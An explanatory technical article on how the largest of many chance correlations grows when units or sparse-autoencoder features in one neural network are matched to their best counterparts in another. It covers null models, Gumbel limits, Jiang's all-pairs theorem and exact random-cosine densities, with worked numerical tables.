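# Extreme-value statistics of the maximum correlation over many candidate units

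## Matching a unit in one network to its best counterpart in another

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers that control each layer, called weights, start out random and change during training. Two networks of the same design that start from different random weights usually perform about equally well after training. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting weights, and the accuracies all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then asked whether the four networks had also learned the same internal parts.

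The usual way to match a unit in one network to its best counterpart in another is to compare it with every unit in the second network and keep the highest correlation. This maximum is biased upward because the highest of several thousand chance correlations can be large even when the two networks have nothing in common, and it grows with the number of units searched. Extreme-value statistics, the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest of many random values, can be used to calculate how large a maximum to expect by chance.

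### Neurons and dictionary features

A neuron multiplies each number in the list $x$ that reaches its layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum: $a(x) = \phi(w \cdot x + b)$. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. In a language model, an input is one token (a word or a piece of a word) along with the text before it, so a million tokens of text give each neuron a list of a million activations.

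Individual neurons often resist a simple description. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause, in their view, is that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own combination of neurons, which amounts to its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find those directions. It rewrites a layer's activation vector $x$ as

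$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed vector of length one, the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, which is zero or positive. Training pushes the sum close to $x$ while keeping nearly all of the $f_i$ at zero on any given input. The features form a dictionary, which usually has far more entries than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

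A neuron and an SAE feature both have one activation value per input, and the word "unit" covers either.

The idea that separately trained networks contain the same units is called universality, after a claim by Olah and colleagues (2020) in *Zoom In* that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if this is largely true, a painstaking analysis of one model would carry over to others, and researchers could build something like a periodic table of neural circuits, whereas such manual work makes much less sense if every model is different. An SAE feature that also appears in a second network is less likely to be an accident of the procedure that found it.

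Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. By contrast, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a fixed stock of underlying features, which larger and larger dictionaries gradually recover. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is across seeds and the second across sizes, and a small dictionary holds mostly common features. Both percentages depend on the rule used to decide whether two units match.

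### The best-match score

The target unit is the unit in the first network, and the candidates are the $M$ units in the second network that a researcher compares it with. Two similarity scores are common.

Pearson correlation compares activations. If the target has activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on $n$ inputs, and candidate $j$ has activations $b_{j1}, \dots, b_{jn}$ on the same inputs, then

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_{jt} - \bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{jt} - \bar b_j)^2}} ,$$

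where a bar marks an average over the inputs. The result lies between −1 and 1. It does not change if one unit's activations are all ten times larger, which is why Li and colleagues chose it. They worried that correlation might miss more complicated relationships, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, a measure that picks up any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

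The cosine similarity between decoder directions $u$ and $v_j$, with $d$ components each, is $c_j = u \cdot v_j / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v_j \rVert)$, or the dot product when both have length one. Pearson correlation is also a cosine, taken between two lists of $n$ activations after subtracting each list's average. It therefore measures an angle in $n$ dimensions, while the cosine similarity of decoder directions measures an angle in $d$ dimensions.

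Cosine similarity makes sense only if the two directions are in the same coordinate system. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of one network share a coordinate system, but two networks in general do not, because nothing makes the seventeenth coordinate of one correspond to the seventeenth coordinate of the other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared separately trained copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, and concluded that their coordinates differ by what is statistically a random rotation. This conclusion needs some care, because McCann also reports best-match cosines averaging 0.91 to 0.93 between SAE directions from those same copies, and a random rotation should have left the directions almost unrelated. Activation correlation avoids the problem because it needs only a shared set of inputs, so *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models*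 (2024) uses it to pair SAE features from different models.

Whichever score $s_j$ a researcher picks, the best-match score is the largest one:

$$S_{\max} = \max_{1 \le j \le M} s_j .$$

Several target units may pick the same candidate under this rule. Some researchers require one-to-one pairings, though the choice may not matter much in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both methods on SAEs with 16,384 features, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%. They count a feature as reappearing in another SAE when its best-match cosine is at least 0.7. Peng and colleagues use the same cut-off by default. Both papers take this value from earlier work and also try others.

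Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer language models from different seeds and gave each a dictionary of 4,096 features. For each feature in the first model, they found the most correlated feature in the second. The median correlation of these best matches was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search among neurons. Neither median is very informative without knowing what unrelated units would have scored, though features may well agree strongly and neurons only moderately. The searches also differed in size, with 4,096 candidates for each feature and only 512 for each neuron.

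### How a maximum over chance scores goes wrong

Suppose the target has no counterpart, and its score with any one candidate is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. A single score is more than two standard deviations above zero about 2.3% of the time. The probability that at least one score is that high is 21% with ten independent candidates and 90% with a hundred. With a thousand, about 23 scores should be that high, and the probability of having none is roughly one in ten billion.

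The winner is usually well past two standard deviations. Among a thousand independent candidates the median best score is about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. If the standard deviation of a single correlation is 0.05, that makes a best-match score of 0.16 out of nothing. Someone who had picked one candidate in advance and found 0.16 could fairly call it significant, as it would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. After a search through a thousand candidates it is the expected outcome. (The maximum keeps rising as $M$ grows, though very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$.)

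In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe the same problem for layers rather than units. Researchers who compare two networks often score every pair of layers and report the highest score, so deeper networks can look more alike because they have more pairs. Gröger et al. argue that a similarity score can't be interpreted without a baseline.

The baseline comes from a null model, which specifies how the scores would be distributed if there were no real counterpart, like the thousand independent normal draws above. The chance floor is the typical best-match score under that model, 0.16 in the example. The selection inflation is the amount by which the largest chance score exceeds a typical one. It is also 0.16 in the example, but only because a typical score there is zero. If unrelated units typically correlated at 0.10 under the null model,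 the floor would be higher than the inflation.

### Where the spread of a single score comes from

The chance floor scales with the spread of a single chance score. That spread, 0.05 here, could come from three sources, each with a different remedy.

One source of chance correlation is the finite number of inputs. Two units with independent activations still show some correlation in a sample, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.05 for 401 inputs. The standard deviation shrinks with more data. At the 100 million tokens in the GPT-2 neuron study by Gurnee and colleagues, it would be about 0.0001, too small to matter even after a search over many thousands of candidates. The true figure is larger because neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent draws, but it could be many times larger and still be negligible.

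The finite number of vector components plays the same role for cosine similarity. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of one of the models that Peng and colleagues studied. More text does not reduce this spread, because the size of the network fixes $d$. A cosine of 0.7 in 3,072 dimensions is almost 39 standard deviations from zero, so directions distributed uniformly at random would almost never produce it, even in a very wide dictionary. Chance could explain such matches only if the directions were distributed unevenly.

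The remaining source of correlation between unrelated units is shared inputs that vary mostly in a few directions. Two unrelated units will often both follow one of these directions, and adding more inputs then doesn't bring their correlation to zero. The effective dimension measures how many such directions there are.

### What "independent networks" can mean

People call networks independently trained when their starting weights were drawn separately, but this does not make their activations statistically independent. For example, suppose a neuron in one language model is active on dollar signs and a neuron in another is active on digits. Prices contain both, so the two neurons will correlate on ordinary text even though neither is a counterpart of the other. Networks with separately drawn random weights have activations that are independent *given* the inputs, but when both networks process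 the same text, that text is a common cause of their activations.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks from a trained image classifier by adding different heavy noise to every weight. They compared first-layer activations on 20 images using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for whole layers that reaches 1 when both layers place the same inputs close together. The random pair scored 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images scored 0.95. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the part that the similarity of the images themselves could predict, the random pair fell to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72. Some of the original 0.99 may also come from using so few images. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA has a positive baseline even for unrelated activations,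 and that this baseline grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs.

Training two networks on the same data also makes their weights statistically dependent. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) proves an extreme case in which networks that learn the same statistics from small random starting weights end up with identical similarity structure in their hidden layers, provided that they solve the task with the smallest possible weights. Believers in universality hope to find this kind of dependence, so a null model ought to remove it while keeping the common text. SAEs can share even more of their training. Gerasimov and colleagues fed every SAE the same activations in the same order, so their runs differed only in starting weights.

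Several null models are possible, and they rule out different explanations for a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations on one text are paired with the other network's activations on a different text. Each unit keeps its own range of activations, but the shuffle removes every link between the networks, including the shared text. A score above those from shuffled data rules out sampling noise, but the two units may still match only because both respond to surface features of the text, such as dollar signs and digits.

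Running the whole analysis on an untrained network is a stricter check, because the text stays the same and only the learning is missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging demonstration in which standard methods found apparent activity in a dead salmon, an error that correcting for multiple comparisons would have prevented. The paper applies the label to any analysis that still returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the untrained-network check by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of cosine cut-offs, far fewer features reappeared in nearly every run for the random model than for the trained one. Automatically written descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly for accuracy.

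## How the largest of many independent chance correlations grows with their number

The simplest null model for a best-match search has $M$ candidates whose scores are independent and share one distribution. Candidates in a real network overlap, so the model is an idealisation, but its chance floor can be calculated exactly.

If the candidates are mutually independent, their correlations with the target are also independent once the target's activations are fixed, even though every correlation involves the same target.

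### From one score to the best of M

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single chance score is at most $x$. The largest of $M$ scores is at most $x$ exactly when all $M$ of them are, and the probabilities of independent events multiply:

$$P(S_{\max} \le x) = F(x)^M .$$

This formula is exact. Setting it equal to 1/2 gives the median best score. For 1,000 candidates, $F(x)$ must then be 0.99931, which gives the 3.2 standard deviations in the earlier example.

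The same formula is easier to use in terms of the tail, $P(s > x) = 1 - F(x)$. On average $M \cdot P(s > x)$ candidates score above $x$, and when the tail probability is small,

$$F(x)^M = \bigl(1 - P(s > x)\bigr)^M \approx e^{-M \cdot P(s > x)} .$$

The right-hand side is the Poisson formula for seeing none of a rare event. The maximum therefore tends to lie near the level that about one candidate should pass:

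$$M \cdot P(s > x) \approx 1 .$$

If one chance score is expected to exceed a given level, the probability that none does is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so the highest score is usually a little above that level. Changing the expected number from 1 to 0.69 gives the median of the highest score. Changing it to 0.05 gives a level that the best of $M$ chance scores exceeds in just under 5% of searches, which is the Bonferroni correction for multiple testing. For 1,000 candidates and a single-score standard deviation of 0.05, this level is about 0.19, so a best-match score of 0.20 would be hard to get by chance.

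The quantile rule holds for any distribution, and it shows that the maximum grows more slowly when the tail thins faster. If the tail shrinks like $e^{-x}$, each tenfold increase in $M$ adds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to the maximum. If it shrinks like $1/x^2$, each tenfold increase multiplies the maximum by about 3.2. A Gaussian tail thins faster than either, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

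### The Gaussian case

The correlation between two independent units over many inputs is close to normal, with mean zero and some standard deviation $\sigma$. Write the threshold as $x = \sigma z$. Far from the centre, the tail of a standard normal variable $Z$ is approximately

$$P(Z > z) \approx \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

Setting $M$ times this equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{z^2}{2} + \ln z + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi = \ln M .$$

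For very large $M$ the first term on the left dominates, so $z \approx \sqrt{2\ln M}$ and

$$S_{\max} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln M} .$$

The two neglected terms still matter at realistic sizes. Putting $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ in place of $z$ inside the logarithm gives $z^2 \approx 2\ln M - \ln\ln M - \ln 4\pi$, and a first-order expansion of the square root gives

$$b_M = \ell - \frac{\ln(4\pi \ln M)}{2\ell}, \qquad \text{where } \ell = \sqrt{2\ln M} .$$

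Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, prove that the square of the exact quantile, the $z$ at which $M \cdot P(Z > z) = 1$, always lies between $2\ln M - \ln(4\pi\ln M)$ and $2\ln M$. The leading term therefore overshoots the quantile at every $M$. It also overshoots the expected maximum. All the scores in this table are in standard deviations of a single score:

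| Candidates $M$ | $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ | Exact quantile, $M \cdot P = 1$ | Expected maximum | Level passed by 5% of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.09 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.72 | 3.85 | 4.41 |
| 100,000 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 4.38 | 4.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.75 | 4.86 | 5.32 |

The formula $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$ exceeds the expected maximum by 15% at a thousand candidates and by 8% at a million. A researcher who used it as the chance floor would set the floor too high and might dismiss some real matches.

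Increasing the number of candidates from a thousand to ten thousand raises the expected maximum by 0.61 standard deviations, and the next two tenfold increases add 0.53 and 0.48. Doubling the number of candidates $M$ adds about 0.19 at a thousand and 0.15 at a hundred thousand, or roughly $\ln 2/\sqrt{2\ln M}$. The widest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained is 256 times as wide as the narrowest, but its expected maximum is only 46% higher (4.44 versus 3.04).

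This growth is slow enough to settle one doubt about their comparison of features with neurons, in which each feature had eight times as many candidates as each neuron. Under the independent Gaussian model the extra candidates add about 0.6 standard deviations. To produce the whole gap of 0.26 between the two medians, a single chance correlation would need a standard deviation of about 0.45. Unless unrelated units in those models correlate wildly, the size of the search explains only a small part of the difference. (The calculation assumes that single scores are equally spread for features and for neurons, which may not be true.)

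### The Gumbel limit

The maximum varies from one search to the next, and near $b_M$ its distribution has a simple form. Raising the threshold from $z$ to $z + \delta$ multiplies the normal tail by roughly $e^{-z\delta}$. A step of $y/\sqrt{2\ln M}$ above $b_M$ therefore cuts the expected number of higher scores from about 1 to about $e^{-y}$. The probability that there are none is then $\exp(-e^{-y})$, and as $M$ grows,

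$$P\left(\sqrt{2\ln M}\,(Z_{\max} - b_M) \le y\right) \to \exp(-e^{-y}) .$$

The function on the right is the standard Gumbel distribution. The centring constant is $b_M$ and the scale is $1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, trace the problem to Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and credit Gnedenko with the rigorous conditions for convergence in 1943.

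The Gumbel distribution has mean 0.577 (Euler's constant), so the expected maximum is approximately $b_M + 0.577/\sqrt{2\ln M}$. This gives 3.27 for a thousand candidates, where the true value is 3.24, and 4.88 for a million, where the true value is 4.86. The Gumbel distribution has standard deviation $\pi/\sqrt{6}$, or 1.28, so the standard deviation of the maximum is approximately $1.28/\sqrt{2\ln M}$. It falls from about 0.35 standard deviations of a single score at a thousand candidates to about 0.25 at a million.

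Searching more candidates therefore makes the chance maximum larger and more predictable. Its spread falls from 11% of its mean with a thousand candidates to 5% with a million. *On the rate of concentration of maxima in Gaussian arrays* (2019) identifies $1/\ln M$ as the best possible rate for this concentration, for independent scores and many kinds of dependent ones.

The narrow spread of the maximum can make a histogram of best-match scores misleading. Suppose that 5,000 target units have no counterparts among 1,000 candidates, and that a single chance correlation has standard deviation 0.05. The best-match scores will cluster near 0.16 rather than zero, with a standard deviation below 0.02 and a somewhat longer right tail. This could easily be mistaken for a weak but consistent correspondence between the networks.

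### Slow convergence

In a phrase that Gasull and colleagues quote, Fisher and Tippett wrote that the normal maximum approaches its limit "with extreme slowness". Lei and colleagues give the exact rate for the constants above. The largest gap between the true distribution function and the Gumbel one shrinks like

$$\frac{(\ln\ln M)^2}{16\,e\,\ln M} .$$

The formula describes the limit and understates the gap at ordinary numbers of candidates. The Gumbel approximation gives a 36.8% probability that the maximum falls below $b_M$, while the exact probability is 40.0% for a thousand candidates and 39.1% for a million. Increasing the number of candidates a thousandfold therefore removes less than a third of the approximation's error.

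Better centring and scale constants reduce the error more. Peter Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of these constants can make the error shrink faster than $1/\ln M$, but the choice does affect the multiplier in front of that rate. Gasull and colleagues centre on the exact quantile $b = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/M)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and use the scale $b/(1 + b^2)$. At $M = 1{,}000$, the largest error in their numerical results is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the constants that Hall analysed.

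The slow convergence comes entirely from approximating the tail with the Gumbel form. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) splits the approximation into steps and bounds the error of each. The Poisson step, which replaces $F(x)^M$ by $e^{-M \cdot P(s > x)}$, has an error of order $\ln M/M$, which is negligible for thousands of candidates. The final step to the Gumbel distribution has an error of order $(\ln\ln M)^2/\ln M$. Anyone who needs a number for a particular study can compute $F(x)^M$ directly. The Gumbel formula is mainly useful for showing how the floor and its spread depend on $M$.

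### Sampling noise with many inputs and with few

With $\sigma$ close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent inputs, the chance floor from sampling noise alone is the expected maximum in the table divided by $\sqrt{n}$. A medium-sized GPT-2 model has 98,304 neurons. For about 100,000 candidates and 100 million inputs, the expected best-match score is

$$4.38 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0004 .$$

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, which raises this floor. If 100 million tokens were equivalent to only a million independent inputs, the floor would be 0.004. If they were equivalent to only ten thousand, which seems very pessimistic, it would be 0.04. Even 0.04 is far below what researchers would count as a match.

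By the same calculation, keeping the expected maximum chance correlation below 0.01 with 100,000 candidates takes about 190,000 independent inputs. The square of the maximum grows roughly like $2\ln M$, so searching ten times as many candidates takes only about 23% more data to stay below the same limit.

Chance correlations are much larger in fields with few observations. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) uses gene-expression data from 90 people, with 47,292 measurements per person, any of which might correlate with the gene of interest. If all the measurements were independent, the largest absolute correlation would be about 0.44 by chance. The Gaussian formula gives a slightly higher 0.46. The lower figure comes from an exact result for independent Gaussian variables, used in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models* (Gong, Zhang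 and Liu, 2017), that the square of a single correlation follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$. The Gaussian formula does not account for the fact that a correlation cannot exceed one, which matters once $\ln M$ is no longer small compared with $n$.

The Gaussian formula also requires the normal approximation to hold four or five standard deviations out, where the ordinary central limit theorem guarantees little. Heiny, Mikosch and Yslas (2020), in *Point process convergence for the off-diagonal entries of sample covariance matrices*, give conditions for the maximum of $M$ independent sums, each with $n$ terms. If the terms have exponentially thin tails, the Gumbel limit holds as long as $\ln M$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$. If they have only $s$ finite moments (averages of powers up to the $s$-th), $M$ may grow no faster than $n^{(s-2)/2}$. These conditions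 are asymptotic and give no cut-off for a given $n$, but the margin looks comfortable for ordinary neurons, since $n^{1/3}$ is 464 for 100 million inputs and $\ln M$ is 11.5 for $M = 100{,}000$. The margin is much less comfortable for features active on only a handful of inputs, because a few shared activations can then determine the whole correlation.

### Signed and absolute correlations

The best-match score is signed, so a candidate with correlation −0.9 ranks below one with 0.1, but most theorems about large correlations concern the largest absolute value. For a symmetric score, $P(|s| > x) = 2P(s > x)$, so the quantile rule treats $M$ absolute scores like $2M$ signed ones. Heiny and colleagues show why this works for large searches. The largest and smallest scores become independent in the limit, so the two tails behave like separate sets of candidates.

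Taking absolute values therefore raises the floor exactly as much as doubling the dictionary width, by 0.19 standard deviations at a thousand candidates. In squared form the centring changes from $2\ln M - \ln\ln M - \ln 4\pi$ for signed scores to $2\ln M - \ln\ln M - \ln\pi$ for absolute ones. Fan and colleagues state the absolute version for one target and $M$ independent candidates as

$$P\left(n R^2 - 2\ln M + \ln\ln M \le t\right) \to \exp\left(-\frac{e^{-t/2}}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right),$$

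where $R$ is the largest absolute correlation. Their theorem requires $\ln M$ to grow more slowly than $n^{1/7}$, though they suspect that $n^{1/3}$ would be enough.

The choice between signed and absolute correlation should depend on what counts as a counterpart. SAE feature activations are never negative, so a feature that switches off whenever the target switches on is not the same feature. Two neurons with a strong negative correlation may be tracking the same quantity with opposite signs, so a study of neurons could reasonably accept them as a match. The baseline has to use the same convention as the search, because a study that ranks candidates by absolute correlation but compares the best match with signed maxima will set its baseline slightly too low.

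### One target, one set or two sets

The number of scores in the search is easy to get wrong, because the literature contains theorems about three different maxima:

| What the search covers | Number of scores | Leading term of $(S_{\max}/\sigma)^2$ | Expected maximum for sets of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target against $M$ candidates | $M$ | $2\ln M$ | 3.85 |
| All pairs within one set of $p$ units | $p(p-1)/2$ | $4\ln p$ | 5.59 |
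| All pairs across sets of $p$ and $q$ units | $pq$ | $2\ln p + 2\ln q$ | 5.71 |

In every row, the leading term of the squared maximum is $2\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of scores searched. For the pairs within one set of size $p$, $N$ is about $p^2/2$. The expected maxima are for signed Gaussian scores and are given in standard deviations.

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, describes the one-target problem geometrically, as finding the distance from a randomly placed point on a sphere to the nearest of $p$ other points. The corresponding problem for all pairs within one set is to find the distance between the two closest of the $p$ points. This second distance is usually much smaller, for the same reason that a room may well contain two people who share a birthday although nobody shares yours.

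*Testing Independence Between High-Dimensional Random Vectors Using Rank-Based Max-Sum Tests* (2024) covers the search for correlations between two sets of variables, with $p$ in one set and $q$ in the other. It uses rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values, and sets the squared threshold for all $N = pq$ pairs at $2\ln N - \ln\ln N$ plus a constant. The centring is the same as for one target and $N$ candidates.

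A study that matches every unit in one network to its best counterpart in another repeats the one-target search for each unit. The average or median of its best-match scores should be compared with the $2\ln M$ row. If the study then picks out the pair with the highest correlation, it has searched all $pq$ combinations. Suppose that two unrelated networks have 10,000 units each and that single scores have standard deviation 0.05. The typical best match for one target is 0.19, and only 5% of targets exceed 0.22. The best pair overall should reach about 0.29. A reported best pair with a correlation of 0.25 would therefore look significant against the one-target threshold of 0.22, although it is weaker than the best pair that chance usually produces.

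The opposite mistake is to test a typical match against an all-pairs threshold. That threshold is higher by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when the sets are the same size, and it would reject many real but moderate matches.

### Jiang's theorem on all pairs

Tiefeng Jiang proved the standard result about all pairs within one set in 2004. Li, Qi and Rosalsky (2010), in *On Jiang's asymptotic distribution of the largest entry*, restate it. Take a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns of independent random numbers from one distribution, and let $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion. Compute the correlation between every two columns, and let $L_n$ be the largest absolute value. If the distribution has slightly more than 30 finite moments, then

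$$P\left(n L_n^2 - 4\ln p + \ln\ln p \le t\right) \to \exp\left(-\frac{e^{-t/2}}{\sqrt{8\pi}}\right) .$$

In unit matching, the rows are inputs and the columns are units. Jiang also proved that $L_n$ divided by $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ converges to 2.

The constant $\sqrt{8\pi}$ follows from the quantile rule. At the squared threshold $z^2 = 4\ln p - \ln\ln p + t$, the two-sided normal tail is about $e^{-t/2}/(p^2\sqrt{2\pi})$. Multiplying by the $p^2/2$ pairs gives an expected $e^{-t/2}/\sqrt{8\pi}$ pairs above the threshold, so the probability that no pair exceeds it is $\exp(-e^{-t/2}/\sqrt{8\pi})$.

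This derivation treats the pairs as independent, but they are not, because each column belongs to $p-1$ of them. If column 1 correlates strongly with columns 2 and 3, the correlation between columns 2 and 3 is likely to be positive. The hard part of the theorem is showing that this dependence is too weak to affect the maximum. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, use the Chen–Stein method, which shows that the number of rare events is close to Poisson when each event depends on only a few of the others.

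Jiang wanted to test whether many variables are independent. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, Jiang's theorem gives a median of 0.15 for the largest absolute correlation between any two units, and a 5% critical value of 0.17. The largest absolute correlation between one target unit and the other 999 would typically be only 0.11.

Later work relaxed both the moment condition and the limit on $p$. When $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion, six finite moments are sufficient, and according to Heiny and colleagues, no much weaker condition is. Thin tails matter because a single input on which two units both take enormous values can dominate their correlation, and with about $p^2/2$ pairs this has many chances to happen. Cai and Jiang showed that the same limit holds for normal or bounded activations even when units far outnumber inputs, as long as $\ln p$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$.

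The limit also describes searches of realistic size reasonably well. In *Coherence of high-dimensional random matrices in a Gaussian case*, Boucher, Chauveau and Zani (2021) simulated Gaussian data with up to 5,000 rows, using 44,112 columns at 4,000 rows. Over 200 runs at each size, the simulated distribution moved closer to the theoretical one as the data grew. Columns with nearby positions were correlated, but Jiang's limit still held when the search left out the closest pairs.

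Stronger dependence among the variables can change the limiting distribution of the largest correlation. *Asymptotic Distributions of Largest Pearson Correlation Coefficients under Dependent Structures* (2023) studies Gaussian variables whose correlation depends only on how far apart they are in a sequence. In one borderline case, the limit is the larger of two independent Gumbel variables. In another, it is a weighted sum of a normal variable and a Gumbel-type one.

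## Limits for similarities that cannot exceed one and for rarely active features

The Gaussian model assigns some probability to scores above one, but no cosine or correlation can exceed one. The formula $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$ therefore overestimates the chance floor when a cosine has only a few dimensions to vary in. For 16,384 candidates in 16 dimensions, it gives a cosine of 1.10. For features that are almost never active, the formula underestimates the chance floor, and the true value can be more than twenty times as high.

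### The exact density of a random cosine

Suppose the null model draws each candidate direction uniformly from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The sphere looks the same from every direction, so the target can sit at the north pole, and a candidate's cosine with it is then the candidate's height $t$. Points at height $t$ lie on a ring of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$. The ring has $d-2$ dimensions, and a thin band around it is wider where the sphere slopes more gently, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-t^2}$. Multiplying the two gives the density

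$$g(t) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 < t < 1 .$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, and here it only makes the total probability equal one. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In higher dimensions the density peaks at zero, and the peak narrows as $d$ grows.

The logarithm of the density is $-\frac{d-3}{2}\left(t^2 + \frac{t^4}{2} + \dots\right)$ plus a constant. The $t^2$ term alone would give a normal distribution with variance close to $1/d$. The $t^4$ term makes the tail thinner than the normal tail, and it matters once $d\,t^4$ is no longer small.

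Pearson correlation follows the same density with one fewer dimension, because subtracting the average removes one, so the exponent for $n$ inputs is $(n-4)/2$. Cai and Jiang (2011) point out in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* that the correlation between two unrelated units is uniform between −1 and 1 when there are four inputs, and is always exactly −1 or 1 when there are two.

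The chance maximum comes from the tail of $g$, the integral from $x$ to 1, put into the formula $F(x)^M = 1/2$. The integral is easy to evaluate, because $\sqrt{d-1}\,s/\sqrt{1-s^2}$ has Student's $t$ distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom, which any statistics package includes. When $d$ is large, a good approximation is

$$P(s > x) \approx \frac{(1-x^2)^{(d-1)/2}}{x\sqrt{2\pi d}} .$$

### 8,192 candidates in 128 dimensions

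Take $M = 8{,}192$ and $d = 128$, the size of one learned dictionary that researchers have compared with random ones. The leading formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 8192}{128}} = \sqrt{\frac{18.02}{128}} \approx 0.375 .$$

With the exact tail, an average of one in 8,192 random candidates scores above 0.318, and the median best match is 0.325, so the chance floor is about 0.32. The best candidate exceeds 0.375 in slightly less than 5% of searches, so treating 0.375 as a typical chance score amounts to applying a 5% significance test.

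Most of the error comes from dropping the logarithmic terms, not from the limit at one. If the scores were exactly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{128}$, we would expect one candidate to exceed 0.324, so dropping those terms accounts for about 0.05 of the overshoot. The thinner tail of the cosine accounts for less than 0.01.

The balance changes in lower dimensions. The table gives median best matches among 16,384 random candidates:

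| Dimension $d$ | $\sqrt{2\ln M/d}$ | Median, normal scores | Median, exact cosine density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 768 | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| 3,072 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The normal distribution is accurate enough at the width of even a small language model, as long as the calculation uses the exact normal quantile. Below about a hundred dimensions, using the exact density is worth the small extra effort.

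### How few dimensions make 0.7 a chance match

The row for 24 dimensions applies to the cosine cut-off of 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues used for dictionaries of 16,384 features. The best of 16,384 random candidates reaches 0.7 in 55% of searches in 24 dimensions and in 43% of searches in 25 dimensions. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore a common chance match only if the directions vary over no more than about two dozen dimensions.

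The leading formula puts the crossing point at 40 dimensions, because $2\ln M/0.49 = 39.6$. But the exact probability there is about 0.3%, so the formula is badly wrong at this end of the range.

Language models have far more than 24 dimensions, so chance could produce matches at 0.7 only if a dictionary's directions were concentrated in a small part of the space. The calculation shows how small that part would have to be.

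### From all pairs to one target

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distribution of the smallest angle, and therefore the largest cosine, between any two of $n$ random directions. Its theorems cover all pairs within one set. Replacing the number of pairs, about $n^2/2$, with $M$ gives the versions for a single target.

Cai and colleagues illustrate spurious correlation with a response variable that is unrelated to any of its possible predictors. They put $d = 30$ and $n = 50$ into their formula and conclude that chance correlations can be as large as 0.615. That figure is for the best of all 1,225 pairs, whereas for one direction against the other 49, the median of the largest absolute cosine is about 0.44.

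### What happens as the search grows

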